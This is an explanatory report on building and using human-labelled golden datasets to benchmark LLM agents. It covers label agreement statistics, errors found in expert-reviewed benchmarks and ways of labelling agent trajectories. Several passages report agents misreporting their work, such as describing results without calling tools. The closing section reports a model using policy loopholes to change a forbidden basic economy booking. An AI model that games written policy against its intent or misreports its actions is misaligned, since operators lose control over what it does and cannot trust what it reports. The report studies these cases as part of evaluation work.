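# Golden datasets: human-labelled reference sets for aligning and benchmarking LLM agents

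## What a golden dataset is

A golden dataset is a set of cases with human-checked answers or verdicts that a team uses as the standard for judging an AI system. Each case is an item, its recorded answer or verdict is a label, and the people who produce or check labels are labellers. This report focuses on agents, which are language models with tools and surrounding software that act over several steps to complete a task. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a language model alone to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car in various driving conditions. A person can mark a chatbot's text answer right or wrong, but an agent takes actions such as issuing refunds, editing files and booking flights, so an item for testing one needs a test environment the agent can change and a record of how that environment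 should look afterwards.

### One item in full

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refunds, exchanges and address changes. Its support team collects 200 cases and decides what the agent should do in each one. Item 87 might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | "My kettle came with a cracked lid. I want my money back." The customer gives the order number only if the agent asks. |
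| Starting database | Order 5512, delivered nine days ago: one kettle ($39) and one tea towel ($8), paid by card. No earlier refund. |
| Policy | The shop refunds damaged goods in full within 30 days of delivery, to the original card. The agent must get the customer's confirmation first. Refunds above $100 go to a human. |
| Expected outcome | One new refund of $39 to the card. No other record changes. |
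| Label | Refund due, kettle only, no escalation |
| Labeller | Support lead; a second team member checked it |
| Date | 14 October 2026, policy version 7 |

The label is the team's verdict on the case. The expected outcome is the same verdict written as a database state, so software can check it.

Real sets store much the same parts. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wrote 115 items for a shop and 50 for an airline. In one of them a language model plays Mei Davis, a customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the agent can do only one of the two, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The stored answer is a single change to the database (returning the bottle, with the money going to a particular credit card) and two figures, 54.04 and 41.64, that must appear in the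 agent's messages. The score is the product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

An agent that returns the bottle but mentions only one figure therefore scores 0. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still score 1 after breaking the policy, for example by issuing the return without asking the customer to confirm.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents 507 business tasks, each written as x = (b₀, g, T, U, C), where b₀ is the starting database, g is the customer's goal, T is the tools, U is the rules for the simulated customer, and C is a list of hidden checks. An attempt passes only if every check passes. *CXBench* (2026), which covers customer service in regulated industries, has a similar list and adds the draft fields that a customer has to review and confirm.

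Neither formula includes the labeller or the date, though these details matter when the policy changes. If the shop cuts its refund window from 30 days to seven, the label on item 87 becomes wrong, and the team would use the date and policy version to find it. The review system behind *DataSpace* (2026), a benchmark for data-analysis agents, logs every submission, repair and acceptance, along with who acted, the task version and the time.

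### What happens when the agent runs

On a good attempt at item 87, the agent asks for the order number, looks up the order, asks the customer to confirm, calls the refund tool and reports back. The trajectory is the full record of the attempt, including every message, tool call and result. The outcome is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with an agent that tells a customer the flight is booked. The outcome in that case is whether the reservation exists in the database.

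A grader turns the attempt into a score. It can be a script that compares databases, a person, or another language model that reads the trajectory (an LLM judge). A grader makes a false rejection when it fails a correct attempt, for example if the agent refunds the kettle correctly but the script requires one exact closing sentence. It can also make a false acceptance by passing an incorrect attempt, as when a script checks only for a $39 refund and passes an agent that also refunded the tea towel.

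Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task, a worked answer that should pass every grader. If it fails, either the task is broken or the grader is too strict. A reference solution cannot detect a grader that is too lax, so Li and colleagues also confirm that their checks reject an agent that does nothing, and reject wrong, missing or extra changes.

τ-bench's comparison of databases removes variation between one grading and the next, but it still depends on human judgement. Somebody had to decide that the kettle alone deserved a refund, and the script applies that decision on every run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) says the comparison eliminates subjectivity from the assessment, which seems too strong.

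### Three claims in one word

Anyone who calls the shop's 200 cases golden is claiming that the labels are correct, that people assigned them, and that the cases represent the work the agent will get. Industry usage combines these claims. Splunk's *Human Labelled Test Dataset*, a documentation page for a monitoring product, defines a golden set as the data most representative of production, requires human labels, and calls the result the "single source of truth". But any one of the claims can be true of a set when the others are false.

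Human labels can be wrong even when the labellers agree. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026), three people marked 100 trajectories from agents with simulated calendar, weather and medical tools. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.877 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But their reference texts described the task, in terms like "Weather analysis for Mumbai", without giving the answer. Because the tools were deterministic, Gurram could recompute most of the correct results and build an automatic checker on them. The checker disagreed with the human majority on 18 of the 85 trajectories it could assess. The recomputed data supported the checker in 16 of these cases and the human majority in none, and two were ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without calling any tool. Gurram both designed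 the checker and settled the disputes, which is a reason for some caution, though anyone can rerun the simulated tools.

Labels can also be correct without coming from people. *WorkSurface-Bench* (2026), a set of questions about company data, takes its answers from database queries, exact passages in documents and paths through a graph, and software can re-verify every answer. Three people later reviewed a sample of 200 items, and a majority upheld the answer to each one.

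Careful teams are most willing to give up the claim that their dataset is representative. Li and colleagues inspected all 507 of their tasks by hand, but state that the tasks are not a representative sample of enterprise work. They also left out any task for which policy supported conflicting outcomes. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) describes a "golden dataset" of 500 real conversations that includes only those for which two evaluators agreed perfectly on all three qualities they rated. Both exclusions make the labels more reliable, but they probably also make the set easier than the real work because they remove the cases people disagree about. If the shop's team discards every request over which two colleagues disagreed, it will have 200 clean labels, but it won't have tested the agent on the disputed requests.

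A set can also be skewed in the opposite direction. *From Craft to Constitution* (2025) recommends permanently adding each significant production error to the set. This is a sensible guard against repeating mistakes, but it will give the set a higher proportion of problem cases than everyday requests contain.

Some teams aim at all three. The evaluation set in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) contains 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave to a representative spread of real users. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and the majority rating became the golden label. But the researchers excluded any sentence that at least one fact-checker thought needed no assessment, and the answers date from late 2023 and early 2024.

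### Silver sets and other neighbours

*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) reserves "golden" for datasets that people annotate and "silver" for synthetic ones. The labels in a silver dataset come from a model or a rule, with little or no human checking.

Human review can be the only step that separates golden data from silver. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read 602 papers about datasets and fill in a 30-field description of each dataset. For 102 of the papers, 22 volunteers checked the model's entries against the source. Each field received at least three ratings, and a majority vote settled nearly all of them. These 102 papers form the golden part, and the 500 that nobody reviewed form the silver part, which the team offers for developing models and for large-scale analysis. The volunteers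 judged the model's entry partly or wholly wrong in 16.6% of ratings. The silver entries presumably have a similar error rate, although the team selected the two groups of papers differently.

The gap was wider in *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026), where an automatic extractor had labelled real social-service notes with the client's main need, choosing among 18 categories. One researcher relabelled 250 of the notes without seeing the extractor's answers and agreed with 69% of them. Agreement was 85% for housing, but the researcher confirmed only two labels out of ten for the catch-all category "other". The extractor's errors changed the scores of the classifiers being tested but not their ranking. So a silver set may be adequate for comparing two versions but poor for measuring how good either one is. These findings rest on one person's reading of the notes.

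"Silver" describes how much human checking a label has had, not how accurate it is. By the definition above, the unaudited part of *WorkSurface-Bench* is silver, but its labels are probably excellent. By contrast, Gurram found that in 360 of the 945 tasks in the tool-use benchmark described earlier, the tool calls stored as the correct answer contradicted the request. One cause was that the program that generated the tasks drew some values at random for the request, then drew new ones for the answer. Rudd and colleagues note that a team can turn a silver dataset into a golden one by improving it over time. The shop could have a model draft its 200 labels and support staff correct them, though staff might approve the drafts without checking them carefully.

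A public benchmark may contain very good golden items, but they were made for somebody else's work. For example, τ-bench's shop lets a customer return or exchange a delivered order only once, and another shop may have no such rule. Rudd and colleagues add that public items may already be in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination.

Ordinary training data is used to change a model, while a golden test set is used to evaluate it. Splunk suggests 300 to 500 samples for a golden test set and around 4,000 for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The same item cannot serve both purposes, because an agent that has trained on it may pass from memory. Teams therefore keep some items, called held-out items, out of all training and tuning.

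Crowd-work platforms also use the word "gold" for questions with known answers, which they mix into a worker's queue to check that the worker is paying attention. The audit of the social-service notes used a milder check on its labeller, in which 25 of the 250 notes appeared twice. The researcher gave all 25 the same label both times, which is evidence of consistency, though the labels could still be wrong.

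### Where the word comes from

In the late 1970s, medicine borrowed the term "gold standard" from the monetary system to describe the test against which doctors measure other tests. *STARD 2015*, a guideline for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has a condition, and a gold standard as a reference standard without errors (Bossuyt, Reitsma et al., 2015). It also warns that comparing patients only with healthy people may misstate how the test performs in a clinic, which is an older form of the representativeness problem.

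*What is gold standard and what is ground truth?* (Cardoso, Pereira and colleagues, 2014) argues that no perfect gold standard exists in practice. In one of its examples, which resembles Gurram's result, three orthodontists sorted scans of a seam in the palate into five stages of maturity and agreed closely, with kappas from 0.82 to 0.93. Cardoso and colleagues still would not call the method a gold standard until someone had examined the tissue itself.

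Two other fields did the same. Language researchers annotated collections of text by hand and called them gold standard corpora. Search researchers asked people which documents were relevant to a query and scored search engines against those judgments.

### Three uses, and two meanings of "aligning"

The shop can use its 200 cases to check an LLM judge. Staff read recorded attempts, or trajectories, and mark each one pass or fail. The team then compares the judge's verdicts with the staff's labels. Because the labels apply to attempts, each item has to include the attempt as well as the task. *Counsel* (2026) is a dataset for this purpose, built on agents' attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks and a set of coding tasks.

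Scoring agents is the more familiar use. The team runs the agent on every case and reports how often it reaches the expected outcome. On Li and colleagues' tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored highest, reaching the expected outcome in 66.5% of attempts.

The third use is training or tuning the agent. Li and colleagues use the same pass-or-fail verdict as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Their trained version of the open model Qwen3.8-27B passed 60.8% of attempts, compared with 51.7% for the original.

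People use "aligning" for two of these activities. One is tuning a judge's prompt until the judge is highly accurate on the golden set, as Splunk tells its customers to do. Practitioners call this aligning the judge with human verdicts. The other is training an agent to act as the labels prescribe. If the shop reports that it "aligned the system on 200 golden cases", it may have changed how the agent treats customers, or it may have changed only the judge's prompt.

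## When human labels count as truth

When a support lead marks an attempt as a pass, that is one person's opinion. Whether the shop can treat it as truth depends on three properties that people often confuse. Labels *agree* when two people mark the same attempt the same way. A label is *correct* when it matches the thing it describes, such as the refund in the database. A question is *objective* when its right answer does not depend on who answers it. Whether the agent refunded $39 is objective, but whether its message sounded cold is much less so, because two attentive customers can disagree without either having missed anything.

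Papers probably report agreement so often because a team can calculate it from the labels alone. High agreement does not establish correctness. Gurram's three labellers agreed closely, but their majority was wrong on 16 attempts. Low agreement is more informative, because if two people give different answers to an objective question, at least one of them is wrong.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two members of the shop's team, A and B, each mark the same 100 recorded attempts.

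| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| A fails | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 of the 100, which sounds good. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, compares that figure with the agreement their habits alone would produce. A passes 88% of attempts and B passes 87%. If both handed out verdicts at those rates without looking, they would both pass 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.56% of attempts and both fail 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.56%, so they would agree on 78.12%. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that they fill:

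κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812) ≈ 0.31

Kappa is low here because failures are rare. Two labellers who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they notice different faults, so only the failures can show whether they are looking for the same ones. Of the 20 attempts that at least one labeller failed, both failed only five. If failures were as common as passes (say 43 joint passes, 42 joint failures and the same 15 splits), the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

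The estimate is also imprecise because there are so few failures. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about 0 to 0.63 around the kappa of 0.31, so these 100 attempts are barely enough to distinguish poor agreement from fairly good agreement. Some statisticians question kappa's correction for chance, since careful labellers do not guess and it is unclear how chance enters their verdicts. A team can avoid that dispute by publishing the four counts in the table next to the kappa.

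Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from the whole pool would differ. A and B produced 200 labels, of which 175 are passes and 25 are fails, so a random pair differs with probability 2 × 175 × 25 / (200 × 199) ≈ 0.22. The observed disagreement is 0.15, so alpha is 1 − 0.15 / 0.22 ≈ 0.32. With two labellers and two verdicts, alpha is almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more useful when there are many labellers, when some labels are missing, or when the verdicts have an order. *ProactBench* (2026) applies it to verdicts of fail, partial and pass, where a fail against a pass counts as a larger disagreement than a fail against a partial. It reports an alpha of 0.69, with an interval from 0.60 to 0.76.

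Researchers often grade such figures on a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which 0.31 is "fair" and anything from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". These bands are conventions, and they are a poor way to compare agreement across different tasks. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ANT-A, a benchmark of seven labelling tasks with 1,500 items each and five human labels per item. In one task people made a two-way judgement about privacy in medical text, and in another they sorted shopping images into 24 classes. At least four of the five labellers agreed on 80.1% of the privacy items and 82.5% of the images. Yet Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two labellers, was 0.39 for privacy and 0.81 for images. People choosing between two answers agree by chance far more often than people choosing among 24. A team that requires a kappa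 of 0.8 for every label will reject some work about as consistent as the work it accepts.

### Turning several labels into one

Most golden sets store one label per item, so a team that collects several has to combine them. The simplest way is a majority vote. With pass-or-fail labels, a third vote cannot change the result when the first two people agree, so the shop needs a third label only for the 15 items where they disagreed. That takes 215 labels instead of 300. But a majority vote gives careless and careful labellers equal weight, and the stored label does not show whether the vote was narrow or unanimous.

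Labellers can also discuss their disagreements. This works well for simple mistakes, such as a tool call that one labeller overlooked and the other can point to, but less well when a junior labeller defers to a senior one. The labels are no longer independent after discussion, so the team should calculate kappa beforehand.

In expert adjudication, a more qualified person reads the item, usually with the earlier labels and the reasons for them, and decides. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this to have physicists check questions in existing benchmarks. Two reviewers, matched to the questions by subfield, looked at 196 of the questions across four benchmarks and disagreed about 56 (29%). A third review settled each disagreement.

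An adjudicator who sees only the cases where labellers disagree will never find an error that all the labellers made. In the shop's example, nobody would recheck the 80 attempts that both labellers passed, so any false passes among them could go undetected indefinitely. Sending the adjudicator a random sample of the agreed cases as well can reveal such errors with little extra work.

Dawid and Skene published a statistical alternative in 1979, with medicine in mind, where several clinicians may question the same patient and record different answers. Their model treats the truth about each item as unknown and estimates it together with each labeller's error rates. It usually starts by taking the majority votes as provisional truth. From these it estimates how often each person passes a bad attempt or fails a good one. It then recalculates the probable truth of every item, giving more weight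 to labellers with low error rates, and repeats the two steps until the numbers stop moving. For one item, the calculation is:

P(truth = t, given the labels) ∝ p(t) × π₁(l₁ | t) × π₂(l₂ | t) × π₃(l₃ | t)

Here p(t) is the share of items whose true verdict is t, and πⱼ(lⱼ | t) is the probability that labeller j assigns the label lⱼ when the true verdict is t.

Suppose 10% of attempts are truly bad. One careful labeller catches 90% of the bad ones, two hasty labellers catch 40% each, and each of the three wrongly fails 2% of the good ones. If the careful labeller fails an attempt and the other two pass it, a majority vote passes it. Under the model, the weight for a bad attempt is 0.10 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0324, and the weight for a good one is 0.90 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.0173. The attempt therefore has about a 65% probability of being bad, so the model labels it a fail.

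The method needs enough labels from each person to estimate their habits, which is difficult when real failures are scarce. It also assumes that, once the truth is fixed, labellers err independently. Gurram's labellers did not, because the same plausible text misled several of them at once. Given such data, the model would treat the shared mistake as strong evidence and rate the labellers as excellent. (A later section takes up biases that run through a whole pool of labellers.)

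### Experts who agreed on wrong answers

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-documented case of experts approving wrong labels. Its 2,500 very hard academic questions came from specialists, and other experts reviewed the submissions. The research company FutureHouse then checked the chemistry and biology questions against published literature and found that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The benchmark's own team estimated expert disagreement at 15.4% overall and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. For those three subjects, the estimate rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough to count.

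The review process is part of the explanation. The Decoder reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. A reviewer who reads a proposed answer and finds it plausible has not produced a useful second label, because only one person has worked out the answer. Agreement is evidence of correctness only to the extent that the labellers reached their answers independently.

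*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 items in two stages. In the first, outside experts judged the question, answer and explanation separately, several language models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. Only 668 items passed unchanged. In the second, two expert teams independently proposed repairs for items that looked fixable, and an adjudicator chose between the proposals or merged them, producing 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689 were marked "uncertain", each with a note on the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it.

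Fewer than 73% of the answers were wrong, because some of the revised items had a sound question and answer but a faulty explanation, which does not affect a model's score. When the answer itself was defective, it was usually incorrect rather than vague or badly formatted.

One of the corrections concerns speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up language models in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The probability of accepting a word is min(1, P_target / P_draft). The question was what acceptance rate to expect when the same model is both draft and target. The stored answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that graphics chips calculate the two probabilities in slightly different ways. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, because in theory the two probabilities are identical. The correction seems right, but it depends on taking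 the question to be about the algorithm, and someone who took it to be about real hardware could defend the original answer.

Ansari and colleagues found even more problems in the exam's physics questions. They asked physicists to review the 98 of its 202 text-only physics questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. The physicists traced 86 of the failures to a defective question or a wrong stored answer, four to the grader and only eight to the model. So at least 86 of the 202 questions, or about 43%, were defective or had a wrong stored answer. The true share could be higher, because nobody audited the questions the model got right, and a model's answer can match a wrong stored answer.

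### The argument that each item has one correct label

Behind the practice of storing one label per item is an argument that people seldom write out. It goes roughly like this.

1. The item and the written rules together contain everything a labeller needs to answer the question.
2. Given the item and the rules, exactly one answer is correct.
3. A competent labeller who takes enough care will usually find that answer.
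4. So when two labellers differ, at least one of them has made a mistake.
5. So the set should store one label per item, and the team should treat disagreement as error and remove it.

The audits weaken parts of this argument. One physics question that Ansari and colleagues examined asks for an electron's time of flight and gives three options but no distance or timing data. Its stored answer is 33 nanoseconds, but the labeller did not have the information needed to work that out, as the argument requires. The wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam show that competent people miss the correct answer more often than the benchmark's builders assumed. But none of this counts against the premise that one answer is correct, which anyone who corrects an answer key relies on.

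In "Truth Is a Lie" (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty listed seven "myths" of human annotation, starting with the belief that every item has one true reading. Two others are that disagreement is a sign of bad work and that more detailed instructions will eliminate it. They had worked with crowd workers who labelled relations between terms in medical sentences, and they argued that disagreement can come from a vague sentence, overlapping categories or a careless worker. Only carelessness is error in the ordinary sense. In the other cases, the team can learn something about the sentence or the categories from the disagreement, but a majority vote discards that information.

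In a 2022 paper, Barbara Plank gave disagreement between annotators a neutral name, "human label variation". She distinguished it from annotation error and argued that researchers should preserve it when they collect data, train models and evaluate them. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, give the example of two comments that have the same majority label for toxicity, although one divided the raters far more evenly. As *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) explains, researchers who accept Plank's point take the distribution of human answers as the target, rather than using the Dawid-Skene model to estimate a single hidden truth behind the labels.

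The natural reply is that much disagreement comes from rules nobody has finished writing. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) supplies an example. A non-expert and a professional labelling team each labelled the same 90 items from paper abstracts, and their kappa was only 0.17. The study attributes part of the gap to the phrase "substantially resolved", because the codebook never settled how sceptical a reader should be before applying it. (Two frontier language models reached a kappa of 0.60 with each other on the same items. Their shared verdicts matched neither human well, so their consistency is weak evidence that they were right.)

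Ke and colleagues built this reply into their procedure. Ten professional labellers first marked about 50 items from each task and asked about whatever confused them, and the team answered their questions and revised the guidelines. Five people then labelled each item independently. Labellers still disagreed. One item, for example, was a bill from "Leisure Tea House". The guidelines put beverages under food and dining, and leisure venues such as bars and card rooms under culture and leisure. Three labellers chose food and dining, and two chose culture and leisure.

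Ke and colleagues treat such splits as real differences of judgement, but their argument is not strong. They reason that unclear guidelines would scatter the labels at random, whereas only about 1% of items drew five different answers. However, three of the seven tasks offer only two or three labels, so five different answers are impossible there. A rule with two natural readings would also produce a three-to-two split. One more sentence in the guidelines saying where tea houses go would probably end the disagreement about this bill.

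Detailed guidelines don't guarantee agreement either. In the task with the longest guidelines, at 27,529 characters, labellers sorted social media posts by subject, and at least four of five agreed on only 44.8% of the items. In the bill task, where the guidelines were a third as long, the figure was 86.1%. This comparison doesn't show that longer guidelines reduce agreement, because harder tasks presumably get longer guidelines and the posts were much longer than the bills.

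A written rule can also change the question labellers are answering. Once the shop decides that tea houses count as dining, labellers will agree, and their labels will be correct under the rule. But the rule doesn't affect whether a customer thinks of the visit as a meal or an outing.

### Three cases

The two positions seem to conflict less when applied to particular cases. For example, the right outcome for the cracked kettle in item 87 is a $39 refund.

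Suppose the agent refunds $47, having included the tea towel. Three of five labellers fail the attempt and two pass it. The order, the policy and the refund record determine the answer, and the two who passed it overlooked the amount rather than judging it differently. The labelling screen may be hiding the total. Every premise of the single-truth argument holds here, so the team should record a fail instead of "60% fail", and preferably have a script check the amount.

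Now suppose the agent refunds $39 correctly and adds, "Next time, open the box before you complain." Again three labellers fail the attempt and two pass it. That single verdict mixes two questions. If the team asked them separately, all five labellers would agree that the refund is correct and disagree only about whether the message is rude. The shop can write a rule against blaming the customer, which this message would break. But such a rule settles only the messages its author thought of, and the shop cares about how customers react. If three customers in five mind the remark, the shop wants to know that proportion. Aroyo, Welty and Plank are right about this case, and the team should store the proportion, preferably from more than five people.

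In the last case, the customer would rather have a new lid than the money. The agent orders a free spare lid, and the policy does not mention spare parts. The labellers disagree about whether that silence permits the order or forbids it. Neither side has missed anything, so it would be unfair to fail either for carelessness. This split also differs from the one over rudeness, because the shop needs a decision, which somebody there has the authority to make, rather than a measure of what proportion of its staff would allow spare lids. Once the support lead writes "the agent may offer only the remedies listed here" into the next version of the policy, the item has one correct label.

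Before that happens, the disagreement is the most useful result of labelling the item, because it reveals a gap in the policy. A majority vote would hide that gap by producing a label that looks like any other. It is better to mark the item as undecided, as Zhai and colleagues did with their 689, and send it to whoever owns the policy. Li and colleagues left such tasks out, which keeps a benchmark clean but would leave a shop unaware of the gap.

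Some questions have one correct label for each item, some can be given one by decision, and some have no single correct label. A team can usually tell which kind it has by asking what would settle a dispute over a label. Another look at the record would settle the first kind, a ruling from someone in charge would settle the second, and nothing would settle the third.

### More items or more labellers

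Another label on an already labelled item costs about as much as the first label on a new one, so a team with a budget for N × K labels chooses between more items (N) and more labels per item (K). Ke and colleagues paid $4,078 for more than 50,000 labels, or under eight cents each. Their labellers had two years of general labelling experience, and specialists cost far more.

For estimating a simple average, such as the share of attempts that pass, labelling new items is better than relabelling old ones. Suppose N items each get K labels, the variance between items is s², and labelling mistakes add variance e² to each label. The variance of the average is then (s² + e²/K) / N. With a fixed budget of B = N × K labels, this equals (K × s² + e²) / B, which is smallest when K is 1. Relabelling reduces only the noise from labelling mistakes, while adding items also reduces the noise from differences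 between items.

Experiments on ranking systems support the same conclusion. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared studies that labelled every document once with studies that labelled half as many documents twice. Labelling each document once consistently produced more stable rankings.

The formula assumes that labelling mistakes cancel out, which they may not, and it does not show whether any particular label is right. Kappa cannot be calculated from a set with only one label per item. Second labels can also be useful in training data. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added controlled amounts of label error to a collection of handwritten digits and found that relabelling old examples helped more as the labels got noisier.

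The case for many labellers is strongest when the goal is to capture the range of opinion. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulates the choice between more items and more labels per item. It uses datasets with several judgements per item, including 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety and 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people rated for toxicity. The simulation generates human labels and answers from two models, one that answers as people do and one that is slightly worse. It varies the number of items and the number of labels per item, and records when a statistical test can tell the models apart. For every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer in total were enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten labels per item. Measures that compare whole distributions of answers gained most from extra labellers. Korn and Welty recommend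 more items for checking a model against the majority vote, and more labellers for capturing the spread of views.

That simulation treated every label as if it came from a new person, but real labellers mark many items and carry their habits from one to the next. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this and found that more labels were needed. In the toxicity data, people had rated comments in batches of 20. When the simulation accounted for those batches, comparing two models by majority-vote accuracy took 2,500 labels instead of 500.

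For the same accuracy measure, the best number of labels per item also differed between datasets, at one for the toxicity comments and 40 for the chatbot conversations. A plausible reason is that the comments differ a lot from one another, while many of the conversations divide people in similar proportions, so one person's answer is a poor guide to the majority. This limits the advice to buy items for majority-vote accuracy to cases where most items have a clear majority.

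All of these simulations concern opinions about text, so their exact numbers can't be assumed to hold for refunds. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests LLM judges against panels of three human labels per item, recommends at least 100 items. It also finds that its estimates settle sooner where people agree more, which fits the general pattern.

If the shop can collect 600 labels, it could have two people label the outcome of one attempt at each of its 200 cases, and a third person label the cases where they disagree. At the disagreement rate in the worked example, that would take about 430 labels. With the remaining 170, ten people could each judge the tone of the same 17 messages.

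## What people label when the system is an agent

When an agent issues a refund, for example, a labeller can judge the refund itself, the tool calls that led to it, the messages to the customer or each decision along the way. The team's choice of what to label determines how much the labeller has to read and which mistakes the labels miss.

Suppose the shop's agent handles item 87, the kettle with the cracked lid, like this.

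| Step | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for the order number |
| 2 | Looks up order 5512 |
| 3 | Looks up order 5512 again |
| 4 | Tells the customer that the shop refunds damaged goods within 60 days |
| 5 | Refunds $39 to the card without asking the customer to confirm |
| 6 | Tells the customer that the money is on its way |

The refund is correct, but the agent made two mistakes. The window is 30 days, and the policy requires confirmation before any refund.

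### One attempt, four labels

A person can label **the final outcome** from the request, the starting database and the policy, without seeing the attempt. The same label then works for every later attempt by any agent, so this kind takes the least labelling work. The attempt above passes because the only change to the database is one new $39 refund.

Benchmarks differ in what they count as part of the outcome. According to a comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), AppWorld's tests also check for unintended changes, while ToolSandbox adds intermediate milestones and forbidden events. The people who judged desktop tasks for *CUARewardBench* (2025) failed any attempt that left unwanted changes to undo, but ignored harmless extra clicks.

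Neither of the agent's mistakes changed the database, so an outcome label misses both. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how common this is on τ-bench by having GPT-5 check three models' attempts for broken rules, invented facts, false claims about actions and neglected requests. GPT-5 found at least one such fault in 27% to 78% of the attempts that had passed on outcome, depending on the model and domain. Cao and colleagues then read all 131 flagged passes from the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% of them. On the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 led Kimi-K2-Thinking by 68% to 61% on outcomes alone, but trailed it when faults also counted, with 16% to Kimi's 27%.

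The seriousness of such figures depends on which rules were broken. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found procedural violations in 48 of 58 attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had perfect scores on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. But the model's most frequent violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which few customers would notice.

For **a reference sequence of actions**, the labeller writes down the tool calls that a correct attempt should make. The labeller must know the tools as well as the policy, and the team has to revise the list whenever a tool changes. A strict comparison would fail the attempt above for looking up the order twice. It would also fail an agent that found the order through the customer's email address, which is a valid method. Anthropic advises against checking for an exact sequence because agents regularly find valid routes that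 the test's designers did not expect. Such a comparison also misses the false 60-day claim, because the claim is not a tool call.

Looser versions avoid some of this. Yao and colleagues list only the actions that change the database and let the agent look up anything. Anthropic's sample refund task requires three calls (verifying the customer's identity, refunding no more than $100 and sending a confirmation) and also includes other checks.

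**A rubric.** A rubric splits the verdict into separate criteria. The labeller has to read the whole attempt with the policy and the order record open, and has to do so again for every new attempt. On item 87, the agent would pass on the amount and on reporting its actions truthfully, but fail on getting confirmation and on describing the policy correctly. Cao and colleagues combine their criteria by multiplication:

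U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf

U is the benchmark's own rating of the outcome, and every factor is 0 or 1. The six checks cover whether the agent obeyed the policy (pc), described the policy correctly (pf), did what it claimed to have done (ec), reported data accurately (df), respected the customer's wishes (intent) and answered the customer's questions (qf). Any failure reduces the overall score to 0, so a misquoted refund window counts as heavily as an unauthorised refund. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk. Anthropic prefers partial credit for tasks with several parts.

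A rubric can reject good attempts over wording. Some of the false alarms in the airline tasks came from agents that used a different word for the same thing, such as "forfeited" for "non-refundable". A rubric also misses any fault that no criterion covers.

**Step by step.** The labeller marks each action and needs to see the situation before and after it. Steps 1, 2 and 6 are right, step 3 is redundant and step 4 is wrong. Step 5 is harder to mark because the agent issued the right refund too early. Step labels show where an attempt went wrong, but they take by far the most work. A labeller can also mark down an unusual route if they don't see where it leads.

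### The flight-booking loophole

A result that the customer would welcome can also fail to match the outcome label. In one of τ²-bench's airline tasks, a customer with a basic economy ticket wants to move his flights. The policy forbids flight changes on such tickets, so the expected outcome is a refusal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 used two other rules: passengers may change cabin even in basic economy, and passengers in other cabins may change their flights. Its solution was to upgrade the ticket and then move the flights, which the benchmark scored as a failure.

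Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)". The model's system card is more guarded, and describes a policy-compliant way to do something the policy was meant to prevent. It also reports a second loophole, in which the model cancelled a booking and made a new one on the grounds that this was not a modification.

There is a reasonable case for the label, because a ban on changes achieves little if anyone can get around it in two steps, and an experienced employee would probably realise that. But the agent had only the written policy, which allowed both steps, and the customer would have paid for the upgrade. According to the system card, the agent could also downgrade the ticket afterwards. That would be much harder to defend, because the passenger would end up with a changed basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids.

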